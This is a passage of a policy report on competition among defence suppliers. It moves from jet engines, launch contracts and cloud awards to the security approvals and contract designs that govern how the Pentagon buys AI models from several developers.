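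Later estimates didn't settle the argument. In 2010 GAO raised its estimate of the extra investment to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion but left the break-even point almost unchanged. The Pentagon now calculated that two engines would cost about the same as one over the life of the programme, partly because Congress had already paid for so much of the development. It still wanted to cancel the second engine, because keeping it would have required another $2.9 billion within about six years, for savings that would mostly come much later.

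Robert Gates, then defence secretary, also argued that suppliers would have little to compete for. The Navy and Marine Corps wanted only one engine because ships have limited room for spare parts, and most foreign buyers would choose one too, so only the Air Force would be choosing between engines.

Even an unfinished rival engine may have had some effect on price. In September 2009 GE and Rolls-Royce offered a fixed price for their engine after the first few batches, and two weeks later Pratt & Whitney offered to reduce the price of its own. In late 2010 Pratt & Whitney agreed to a fixed-price contract, reportedly 16% below the cost of the previous batch. Learning on the production line probably explains part of that drop.

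The F-35 has since had trouble with its only engine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a GAO finding that 97% of the engines delivered in 2022 were late, up from 46% in 2017, along with a forecast of $38 billion in extra life-cycle costs. A Pratt & Whitney executive said the delivery data were old. Deliveries also stopped for several months after a crash in December 2022, but that can't explain engines that were late earlier in the year. These problems don't show that cancelling the F136 was a mistake, because it had completed only about 1,200 hours of testing, against more than 13,000 for the F135, and might have had serious problems of its own.

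### Rockets: three contracts and one fallback

Military launch moved from one supplier to several. ULA had a near-monopoly on large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2015, after a lawsuit by SpaceX. In 2020 the two companies won contracts for more than 30 heavy launches planned for fiscal years 2022 to 2027 (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). ULA was to receive about 60% of the work.

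The Space Force then divided the next round into two lanes, with about 30 missions that can tolerate more risk in Lane 1 and about 54 of the most demanding in Lane 2. Lane 1 has an on-ramp, a clause that lets new companies join after the first awards. Albon (2024), in *Space Force picks three firms to compete for $5.6B in launch contracts*, described the opening of a market that SpaceX and ULA had dominated. Novelly (2026), in *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list of national security*, reported that the Space Force had added Impulse Space and Relativity Federal. A newcomer can therefore build a record on less critical missions before the Space Force trusts it with the most important satellites.

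Lane 2 has three suppliers. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) gives the expected missions and values used to calculate the averages.

| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.92 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.37 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.39 billion | $341 million |

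SpaceX now has about 60% of the missions it shares with ULA, which had the larger share in 2020. If SpaceX flew all 54 missions at its own average price, the total would be about $11.4 billion instead of $13.7 billion. By this crude estimate, having two more suppliers raises the cost by about 20%. The true premium could be much smaller, because some missions are harder and SpaceX would probably charge more if it had no rivals.

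In October 2026 the Space Force needed another rocket for six missions because ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, had been grounded. SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that the missions were moved to SpaceX. The Space Force could make the switch because it had already certified SpaceX's rockets and SpaceX flew them often for other customers.

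Blue Origin's case shows that a contract alone does not guarantee a usable supplier. The company became eligible to compete after its New Glenn rocket first flew in January 2025, according to Defense News (2025), although the Space Force had not yet certified the rocket. *SpaceX lands majority of U.S. national security launches awarded for fiscal year* reported that Blue Origin received no missions in the first two rounds and would have its next chance in fiscal 2027. SpaceX won seven of the nine missions in the first round and most of those in the second. Letting Blue Origin compete early gave it a reason to finish its rocket, but in the meantime the Space Force had only two usable suppliers. When one of them failed, the Space Force became more dependent on SpaceX, which now also sells AI to the Pentagon.

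### Cloud computing: a single award that delivered nothing

The Pentagon first tried to buy a department-wide cloud from one company. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials argued that a single cloud would be simpler to secure and connect, and that holding a competition for every order would slow users down.

Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility towards Amazon had influenced the decision, and a judge halted work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which has four suppliers (AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The suppliers receive little for holding the contract,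 because the Pentagon pays them mainly through individual orders.

The single award was supposed to be faster, yet more than three years passed between Microsoft's win and a usable contract. The lawsuit caused much of that delay, so JEDI is weak evidence of whether one cloud would have worked well. The CIA had done better with a single supplier. In 2013 it gave AWS a contract worth up to $600 million, and AWS built it a working classified cloud. The agency didn't move to a contract with five companies until 2020. JEDI was a much larger contract, and a company that expects to be shut out for ten years has a strong reason to sue.

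JWCC reduces that risk, but it doesn't make every user free to change supplier. An office that builds its software on one company's cloud may be as locked in as it would have been under JEDI.

### Evidence from smaller contracts

Large programmes are too few and too different from one another for much statistical analysis. Economists have learned more from small contracts, where they can compare thousands of similar purchases.

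*Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, by Carril and two co-authors, examines a rule that requires officials to advertise purchases above $25,000. The rule lowered prices but increased overruns and delays, probably because officials who don't have to advertise can invite companies known to be reliable. Advertising attracts cheaper bidders that officials know less about. An AI buyer faces the same problem with a supplier that has never run a classified service, although a $25,000 purchase is far smaller than a contract worth up to $200 million.

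*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) examines how the US Air Force asks small companies for research. The Air Force traditionally specified the technology it wanted, and later added open topics that let companies propose their own ideas. The study compares applicants that narrowly won awards with applicants that narrowly lost. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win defence contracts outside the research programme. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, but it made further awards from the same programme more likely. Attracting new companies may depend as much on how the buyer describes its problem as on how many contracts it signs. However, these were small research awards, and few of the companies had to run a service that people relied on every day.

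### What carries over to AI

The cost estimates for a second jet engine are a poor guide to the cost of a second AI supplier. GAO estimated that a second F-35 engine would add $4.5 billion to costs, with $3.0 billion from dividing production between two factories, $1.4 billion from finishing development and about $0.13 billion from setting up support. An AI buyer largely avoids the two largest costs, because the second model already exists and is cheap to copy. The 10% to 40% savings that the F-35 studies required are therefore much too high a bar for a second AI supplier. However, GAO also assumed that maintaining two engines would cost no more than maintaining one, which is optimistic for engines and would be for AI.

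AI also advances much faster than jet engines. The Air Force developed three generations of fighter engine in 40 years, according to *The Next Great Engine War*, while Michael sees the leading AI model change every month or so. A developer that loses one contest can return with a better model within months, so the buyer has less need to give it a share of the order to keep it in business. But a standby may also become inadequate within months. Six-year price commitments like those in the engine contest would suit AI badly unless they covered new models and falling prices.

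Civilian demand helps a supplier survive the loss of a military contract, but it may not preserve the skills that the military needs. In 2007 GE earned only about 15% of its engine revenue from the military, against about 50% for Pratt & Whitney, so GE could survive the loss of the F-35. But the Pentagon's analysts estimated that about 200 of its military engineers could not move their skills to commercial engines. An AI developer excluded from military work would likewise keep training models but lose the security-cleared staff who know how to run them on a classified network.

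The lessons about readiness and bargaining carry over much better. GE gained influence over Pratt & Whitney's behaviour once it had a working engine that the Air Force was willing to buy, and SpaceX could take over ULA's launches because its rockets were already certified. The buyer also has to be able to use both products. The Air Force had the space and the mechanics to maintain two engines, but the Navy did not want two sets of parts on its ships. An AI user whose software works with only one model has the same problem as the Navy, even if the Pentagon has approved many other models.

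## How an AI developer gets approved for classified networks

An AI developer needs approvals from several agencies before it can replace another developer on a classified network. One agency checks the company and its staff, while others check the system that will run the model. The table lists the steps in rough order, though some can happen at the same time.

| Step | Who decides | Advantage of a company already inside |
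|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | An agency or a cleared contractor | Existing customers can sponsor it |
| Facility clearance | DCSA | Its clearance has no expiry date |
| Foreign ownership check | DCSA | Officials have already reviewed its owners |
| Clearances for staff | DCSA | Its cleared engineers can change projects within days |
| Hosting at IL6 or IL7 | DISA | It already owns or rents space in an approved cloud |
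| Security testing | DISA and the NSA, in the case of GenAI.mil | Testers already know its environment |
| Authorisation to operate | The official responsible for the system | It can reuse evidence from earlier approvals |
| Approval of new versions | The same official | It has a routine for updates |

*DCSA is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, and the NSA is the National Security Agency.*

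### Approving the company

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it depends mostly on who owns and runs the company. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The sponsor can act while a contract is still out for bids, but only if the company needs classified information to take part.

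An AI developer that has never done classified work needs a sponsor that wants it for such work. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of a genuine need for classified access among the main reasons officials reject sponsorship requests. OpenAI and Google can find a sponsor easily, but a start-up may have to ask a cloud company or an integrator that already sells a rival's model.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides whether to clear the company. It oversees an estimated 90% to 95% of US classified contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The company must be organised and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need personal security clearances.

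DCSA doesn't publish how long a facility clearance takes. Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, the company has 20 days to file its forms and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints, but DCSA has no matching deadline for its decision. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending. Much of the delay comes from mistakes in the paperwork. Jones reports that DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete. The government charges no fee, so the company pays only to meet the security rules.

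A facility clearance does not expire, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can end it when the company no longer needs access to classified information. If an agency keeps a second supplier in reserve but gives it no classified work, the supplier may lose the clearance it would need to take over. A small but continuing classified task would prevent that.

DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. If it finds any, a companion rule in the eCFR requires it to treat the company as ineligible until safeguards are in place. There is no fixed timetable for negotiating them. The review covers more than majority owners, and by Jones's reading, even a silent investor with a veto on the board counts as one of the company's key managers. Frontier developers raise money from many investors, so they may have more to explain than a small family-owned contractor.

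In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending these ownership checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The law firm Pillsbury puts the number of affected companies at more than 37,000, nearly 20 times as many as before. *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, notes that commercial contracts would not be categorically exempt. A developer might face the check before selling even an unclassified chatbot. That could save it time later but could also lengthen the queue for everyone. Companies would file through DCSA's current data system, and Jones reports that the facility-clearance part of its replacement is not due until fiscal 2028.

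### Clearing the staff

ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that, excluding the slowest 10% of cases, a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 227 days in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and a Secret clearance took 156 days. Two quarters later, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave 60 days for high-risk cases (which include Top Secret) and 40 days for moderate-risk ones (which include Secret). These shorter times cover only the background investigation, not the paperwork before it or the decision afterwards.

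Clearance investigations have become faster, but the number pending rose from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter, so the improvement may not last. GAO has recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start checking whether agencies' clearance data are reliable.

Someone who already has a clearance can move to another part of the Pentagon in about two days. An established contractor can therefore staff a new project within a week, while a newcomer may have to wait months or hire cleared people from its rivals. Few engineers are likely to have both a Top Secret clearance and experience running frontier models, and the richest companies can pay them the most.

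A developer can avoid much of the approval process if a cleared partner installs and runs the model. The developer's employees may then never need to see classified information. Anthropic first reached classified networks with AWS and Palantir as partners. But the developer depends on its partner for access to the customer, and its engineers may be unable to examine a fault that appears only with classified data.

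### Approving the system

A model needs a cloud environment approved for the level of data it will handle before anyone can install it. No public source gives the price of a data centre for IL6 or IL7, but the price is far more than a young AI company would spend on the chance of a contract.

Systems inside an approved cloud can reuse part of its approval. In an interview listed in theCUBE's *AWS Summit DC 2026*, a Palantir architect said that Palantir's authorisation draws directly on one the Pentagon gave AWS. AI models benefit in the same way. In *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS announced on 25 June that models from OpenAI and NVIDIA had approval up to IL5 inside its government cloud, which OpenAI obtained without having to build its own data centre.

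Security testing comes next. A former defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, track what each user may see, gather the data the model will use and anticipate users' requests. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape from it.

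Approval does not establish whether a model performs well. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that IL5 approval covers the environment and the information it may handle, and does not show which model is more accurate.

An official then reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June 2026 that this process can take up to two years, by which time a model would be out of date (GovCIO, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). Newer suppliers had put their own wait at under three months. Both accounts may be right, because Stanley was describing the slowest cases and the suppliers may have started counting only after they had a sponsor, a host and cleared staff.

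Approval doesn't last long in practice, because models change quickly and a major new version can require new tests and a new decision. If a developer releases a major version every three months, military users will always be one version behind if each approval takes three months, and eight versions behind if it takes two years. A developer that runs its own environment has to seek approval for every update itself, whereas a large host can add new versions routinely. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both became available on AWS's model service, and federal staff could use GPT-5.4 through the government cloud, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026).

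### Nine months with one model on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, so a model on it does not need an IL6 environment. It is still the best-documented example of what happens when one developer is approved well before the others.

The GenAI.mil portal opened on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini. In its launch notice, the Department of War, the Pentagon's other name since 2025, promised more models. Around the same time, officials signed an agreement to add Grok. They also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join too. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described it as joining Grok and Gemini, although Grok was not added until more than six months later.

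In June an OpenAI official told a conference that ChatGPT would go live in early July. It went live on 31 August, together with Grok. That was about eight weeks later than forecast, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and 265 days after the portal opened.

Security testing took months, but it may not explain the whole delay. OpenAI's models had IL5 approval in AWS's cloud 67 days before the military's version of ChatGPT launched. That version also stores files and projects and lets users build their own chatbots, so approval of the underlying models was not enough. The Pentagon had to build an environment separate from the commercial product. It hasn't published how much of the delay was due to testing, engineering or contracts.

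Meanwhile, the number of users grew. The counts below all come from officials, as reported by DefenseScoop (2026) for December and June, Breaking Defense for February, Defense One for April, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) for July, and MeriTalk for August.

| Date | Models available | Users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini | 80,000 |
| February 2026 | Gemini | 1.1 million |
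| Late April 2026 | Gemini | More than 1.3 million |
| Mid-June 2026 | Gemini | 1.5 million |
| Early July 2026 | Gemini | Almost 1.7 million |
| 31 August 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | More than 1.7 million |

These numbers are weak evidence of how much people use the portal. Stanley said that over half of the Pentagon's 3.3 million users "have touched it". Fortune (2026) calculated in June that about 43% of the department's staff were using AI, and said the quality of their work was unproven.

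Almost everyone who had tried GenAI.mil by the end of August had started with Gemini, and about two-thirds of them had first used the portal by the time of OpenAI's announcement in February. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that all but one of the services had made it their main AI platform within about two months of the portal's launch. By late April, users had built more than 100,000 agents, AI tools set up for particular tasks. Moving an agent to ChatGPT or Grok means rebuilding or at least retesting it.

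Most of these people had no approved AI tool before December, so opening with Gemini alone was an improvement for them. But they couldn't choose the best model for each task. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. Google also had nine months to get users into the habit of using Gemini. The Pentagon hasn't published how use has divided among the three models since August, so it is unclear whether that advantage has lasted.

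### Remedies for slow approval

Agencies could sponsor more small developers before awarding them a contract. They can already request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if they explain why they need it and formally accept the risk. Since DCSA sends back two-thirds of packages as incomplete, free help with the forms would probably save time at little cost. But sponsorship doesn't give a developer a classified data centre, so it would mostly help those that already have a host.

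CIA director John Ratcliffe plans to cut the time the agency takes to acquire technology from nearly three years to about six months, and to give companies a single point of entry, according to GovCIO. If the agency meets its target, it should be easier for an unknown company to find a sponsor.

Another remedy is for one agency to accept another's approval. The rule already forbids an agency from repeating another's work once a company's facility clearance is final, and transferring a person's clearance within the Pentagon takes about two days. Sharing approvals is harder for systems, because an official who accepts someone else's test results is still held responsible if something goes wrong on their own network. A simple reform would require officials to explain in writing why they need to repeat a test.

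Accepting another agency's earlier approval does not help a developer that has none, and it makes existing approvals more valuable, so it could widen the gap between approved developers and newcomers. Its main benefit is continuity, because an agency that has just lost its only model could quickly bring in one that another agency already uses.

Shared government hosting would help newcomers more. The government would pay for a classified environment where any developer that passed the security checks could install a model. AWS has opened something similar on commercial terms. WWT's *AWS Summit DC 2026* describes a secret cloud where defence contractors can run their own classified work, with Northrop Grumman as the first customer and up to $20 million in credits over three years. However, it is open only to contractors that already have clearance, and AWS controls the infrastructure. According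 to GovCIO's *Federal IT Spotlight at AWS Summit 2026*, DISA also plans to hold a new competition for its joint cloud contract and admit more suppliers, which would give developers more hosts to choose from.

A newcomer using shared hosting would avoid the cost of a data centre but would still have to fit its model into one. For example, the Pentagon spent months preparing an environment for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, even though the platform's users share one portal.

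Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the supplier's way of testing and monitoring changes instead of reassessing the system after every major one. Routine updates can then go in as long as automated checks keep passing, which would help keep a standby from falling several versions behind. But automated checks are better at spotting a missing security patch than a change in how a model answers questions, so an update should also have to pass tests based on users' actual tasks.

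The Pentagon is also piloting AI agents that write the compliance documents for an authorisation. These could help small companies that lack specialists in security paperwork. The agents can save time only on the writing, because officials still have to read the documents and the NSA still has to look for weaknesses. The department says it hopes for faster approvals but has not yet published any results.

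Finally, a government team could run the same tests on every candidate model and share the results with all agencies. Agencies would then know which model was better at which task, which they cannot learn from IL5 approval. If the team used unclassified versions of military tasks, a developer could take part before it had any clearance, and good results might win it a sponsor. However, a compulsory test would create another queue, so it would be better to let agencies use the results as evidence but proceed without them if they choose.

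Of these remedies, shared hosting would probably bring in the most new developers. Continuous authorisation and shared approvals would do more to keep existing second suppliers ready. Sponsorship is the cheapest to expand but has the least effect on its own.

### New safety duties

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

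The list of companies differs considerably from the list of those with Pentagon agreements for IL6 and IL7.

| | Pentagon agreement for classified networks | No such agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team and auditor due by 31 December | Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX | Anthropic, Meta |
| Not among the six | AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, Reflection | |

The accord is not currently a condition of entry. Anthropic has accepted the accord's duties but remains excluded, while Reflection has a Pentagon agreement even though it is not one of the six.

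The duties could still become a condition if procurement officials asked for them. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle could easily afford an auditor. Reflection would find it harder, because much of the cost of a safety team and an audit does not depend on a company's size. If the two together cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 2.5% of a contract worth $200 million a year but half of one worth $10 million.

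Audits could also make entry easier if officials accepted them in place of some of their own checks. How much audits could replace will depend on the standards due at the end of January. An audit of a company's internal controls may show how well it protects its models from theft, but it can't show whether a particular installation on a secret network is safe. If officials make audits compulsory, they could limit the requirement to developers of the most capable models, or pay for a smaller supplier's first audit as part of the cost of having a second source.

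## How contracts divide work among suppliers

Security approval lets the Pentagon use a supplier's model, but the supplier earns nothing until an office places an order. The contract determines which companies can receive orders, how much the Pentagon must spend with each one and whether others can join later.

### The main ways to award work

By default, US law requires full and open competition, in which any responsible company may bid. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows exceptions, for example when only one company can do the work, when the need is unusually urgent, or when advertising the purchase would reveal a secret. Purchases of classified AI easily fit several of these exceptions. Officials must justify most exceptions in writing, and in January 2026 an office that wanted a frontier model on a classified network could truthfully have written that only Anthropic had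 one there. Each such award gives the supplier more experience and makes the next justification easier to write, so a buyer can come to depend on one supplier even if everyone follows the rules.

A less familiar provision of the same law lets an agency exclude a particular supplier from a competition in order to establish or maintain another source, if the agency's head finds that this would probably lower overall costs or serve national defence. The Pentagon could use this power to reserve a classified task for developers other than the one that already does most of the work.

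With a multiple-award contract, an agency picks several companies and then buys from them through task orders. Each company normally gets a fair opportunity to compete for each order, with exceptions, including one for work that follows logically from an earlier order that the agency opened to competition. Companies can challenge only orders above a set value, which prevents challenges from delaying small purchases but also means that nobody outside the agency checks them. The Pentagon's joint cloud contract has four suppliers, yet some of its orders went to one company without competition. Congress told the Pentagon's inspector general to review those orders, according to *Warren Secures Wins on Service Member Safety, Transparency at Defense Department* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

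An on-ramp lets the agency add companies to a contract later, as the Space Force did with rockets. How much it helps depends on how often it opens. If the leading AI model changes every month or so, as Michael says, an on-ramp that opens once a year could leave a newcomer waiting while the lead changes several times.

The Pentagon has bought most of its frontier AI through other transaction agreements, which it uses for prototypes and the production that follows them. These contracts are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms on audits, accounting and intellectual property that a normal contract would impose. That makes them attractive to commercial developers that have never set up their accounts to meet government requirements.

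These agreements can also shut rivals out of production work. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award production to the same company without another competition. Losing companies have few ways to object, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) will generally hear only a complaint that the agency had no right to use this type of agreement. Such a complaint succeeded in 2018, when Oracle challenged a production award to REAN Cloud, an Amazon partner. The Pentagon had announced the award at up to $950 million, then cut it to $65 million. GAO found that the original agreement had not provided for follow-on production and that REAN had not finished the prototype.

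Finally, the Pentagon can buy a model through an integrator such as Palantir, which chooses the model. This can be quick, since the integrator has already dealt with security and connections to the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon has at most held a competition for the integrator's software, not for the model, and it may have no contract with the model's developer for that work. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected volume discounts and less paperwork. It also gave up the chance to consider another company for each of the 75 contracts, although many of them would probably have gone to Palantir anyway.

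| Award tool | Who can compete | Likely effect on the number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Full and open competition | Any responsible company | Many bidders, but often one winner |
| Sole-source exception | One company | Strengthens the current supplier |
| Competition that leaves out one supplier | Everyone else | Creates or preserves a second source |
| Multiple-award contract | The companies chosen at the start | Keeps several eligible, though orders may go to one |
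| On-ramp | Newcomers, when it opens | Adds suppliers if it opens often |
| Other transaction agreement | Companies the agency invites or selects | Attracts commercial firms, then may favour the first winners |
| Purchase through an integrator | Models the integrator considers | Depends on the integrator |

### Ceilings, orders and guarantees

News reports usually describe a contract by its ceiling, the most that the agency can spend under it without changing its terms, but the agency may spend far less. When the Pentagon published OpenAI's award in June 2025, a month before it announced the other three, it gave a ceiling of $200 million but committed only $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. The Pentagon could add money as the work went on, but it had not promised to.

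A contract's ceiling can also be too low. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System had a ceiling of $480 million in 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon modified the contract to raise the ceiling by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion. Rivals that had assessed the opportunity at $480 million had no chance to bid for the larger contract.

The gap between ceiling and orders matters most to a company deciding whether to enter. Suppose a developer must spend $10 million to get its model approved and connected, and keeps 20 cents of each dollar of orders after running costs. It needs $50 million in orders to break even, which is a quarter of a $200 million ceiling. If it expects to receive only 1% of the ceiling, it would lose money by entering.

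An agency can reduce this risk with a guaranteed minimum, a sum it promises to spend with each company. Multiple-award contracts normally include one, but it is often tiny compared with the ceiling. In the example, a guarantee of $25 million in orders would cover half the developer's entry cost. This would cost the agency nothing extra if it would have ordered that much anyway, but if it wanted only $10 million of work, it would pay for $15 million it didn't need.

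A guarantee pays a supplier to do real work, whereas the fixed readiness fee that would suit a standby pays it to be available. Real work tests the model better and helps the company keep its facility clearance. But an office that has to use up a guarantee may send work to the worse of two models, so the fee is probably safer for tasks where quality matters a great deal.

### Four awards in July 2025

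The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were separate agreements, each with its own $200 million ceiling. The cloud suppliers, by contrast, share one pool of orders. Biddle describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, including amendments, and says many are heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses included combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence.

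Almost any military task fits that description. This suited the Pentagon, because officials did not yet know what the models would be good for. But a broad purpose also lets an agency move a supplier to a new task without asking whether a rival would do it better.

The agreements covered engineering as well as access to a model. Anthropic's July 2025 announcement described working prototypes adapted to Pentagon data, and exchanges of technical advice and user feedback. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. Such close work probably produces better tools, but it also means that the supplier's engineers hold much of the knowledge of how a tool works, and they leave when the contract ends.

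According to Biddle, these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The prototype stage was therefore an important competition with few entrants. But it did not shut other companies out of the market. Of the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks ten months later, five had not been among the four in the prototype stage.

The papers include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, which makes OpenAI the best-documented supplier on those networks. In September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers on the other companies. Until those papers are public, outsiders can't compare what the Pentagon offered each developer.

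### Eight agreements in May 2026

The Pentagon signed up eight companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks within nine weeks of breaking with Anthropic. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Michael said the Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on one partner again, so it sought out makers of open models, makers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies, which would give it several ways to get the same capability.

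The mix of proprietary and open-model developers matters because the Pentagon buys something different from each. It rents a proprietary model, and the developer can refuse to renew. The developer of an open model publishes the trained model itself, so the Pentagon can keep running its copy even if the relationship ends, and a contract with that developer mainly covers support and improvements. If the open model is good enough for the task, it gives the Pentagon a fallback that an agreement with another proprietary developer would not.

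The Pentagon has published much less about the terms.

| Subject | What the Pentagon has made public | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | IL6 and IL7 for all eight companies | Which companies already had authorisation when they signed |
| Use | "Lawful operational use" | Which tasks each company's products will do |
| Resources | The companies will provide resources to deploy their products | Who pays for the installation, and how much |
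| Orders | Nothing | Whether any company has a guaranteed minimum |
| Choice of supplier | A wish for several suppliers | How an office decides between them |

The line about resources could mean that the companies pay part of the cost of installing their products. If so, the agreements are more like permission to invest in the hope of winning orders than like purchases. Large companies can afford that risk more easily than Reflection can.

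Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, called the expansion "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that comparing answers from several models teaches people that the models differ in accuracy and speed. This is a good argument for letting users choose, since a purchasing official can't foresee which model will suit each of them. Whether their choices create competition depends on how the Pentagon pays. If it pays for each question, companies earn more when people use their models more, whereas a flat fee would pay every company the same regardless of use.

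A count of eight agreements therefore overstates competition if most orders go to one or two companies. Economists adjust for this with the effective number of suppliers,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one company's share of the work. Eight companies with equal shares give an effective number of eight. If one company gets 70% of the work, two get 10% each, two get 5% each and three get nothing, the effective number is 1.9. The three companies in the Space Force's contest for its most demanding launches give 2.4, based on the missions it expects each to fly. Without published shares, no outsider can do this calculation for the eight AI agreements, and the infrastructure companies would need a separate count.

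### One-dollar AI

Developers have sometimes charged the government almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic then offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. These offers were for ordinary government use and did not cover installation on classified networks.

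The discount saves the agency money in the first year, but afterwards the agency is exposed to hold-up, because the supplier can charge more than its rival by up to the cost of switching. The agency is sure to save money overall only if the discount is larger than the switching cost. Per user, a discount of $200 and a switching cost of $80 would save it at least $120. If the switching cost is $300, it could lose $100.

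The discount is fixed when the agency signs, but the cost of switching suppliers grows when people build agents on the product, as they did with Gemini on GenAI.mil. An agency that accepts a cheap first year should therefore settle the second-year price, and the terms for taking its data and agents elsewhere, before anyone starts using the product.

In 2021 Microsoft promised the US government $150 million of help with federal cybersecurity and gave agencies free upgrades to more expensive licences for a limited time. ProPublica reported in 2024 that agencies found the upgrades hard to remove once installed and went on to pay for them, and that competing security companies lost business. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that this had been the plan. Microsoft said it had only been responding to an urgent request from the White House.

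The AI offers are harder to describe as an attempt at monopoly and look more like competition for new customers. Under US antitrust law, a low price is generally illegal only if it is below cost and the seller is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Four developers made similar offers within two months, so none of them could count on becoming the government's only supplier.

A price of $1 harms developers that can't afford to match it. Each question a model answers costs its developer money, even when the customer pays nothing. A large developer can cover that cost from its other sales, but a smaller one would have to use its investors' money. The $1 price is also a poor guide to what the service will cost on a classified network, which requires dedicated chips and staff with security clearances.

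Banning cheap offers would give up savings. An agency could compare bids by their total price over the period it expects to use the product, including the cost of switching to another supplier, and pay for a trial of a second model during the free year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would also make contractors report large price increases, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA (Website)*. A jump from $1 to a commercial price would be a very large increase, but whether the requirement applied would depend on how the final rule treated commercial products.

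### White House guidance and the Warren–Schmitt bill

In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House told agencies buying AI to protect themselves from lock-in, for example by securing the right to move their data and models, asking for clear prices and making sure that knowledge passes to government staff. The guidance applies to purchases advertised from October 2025 onwards. But it exempts national security systems, where replacing a supplier takes longest. This legal category covers classified networks and systems for intelligence or military command, so the Pentagon has to follow the guidance for an AI tool that handles routine personnel paperwork but not for one that helps choose targets.

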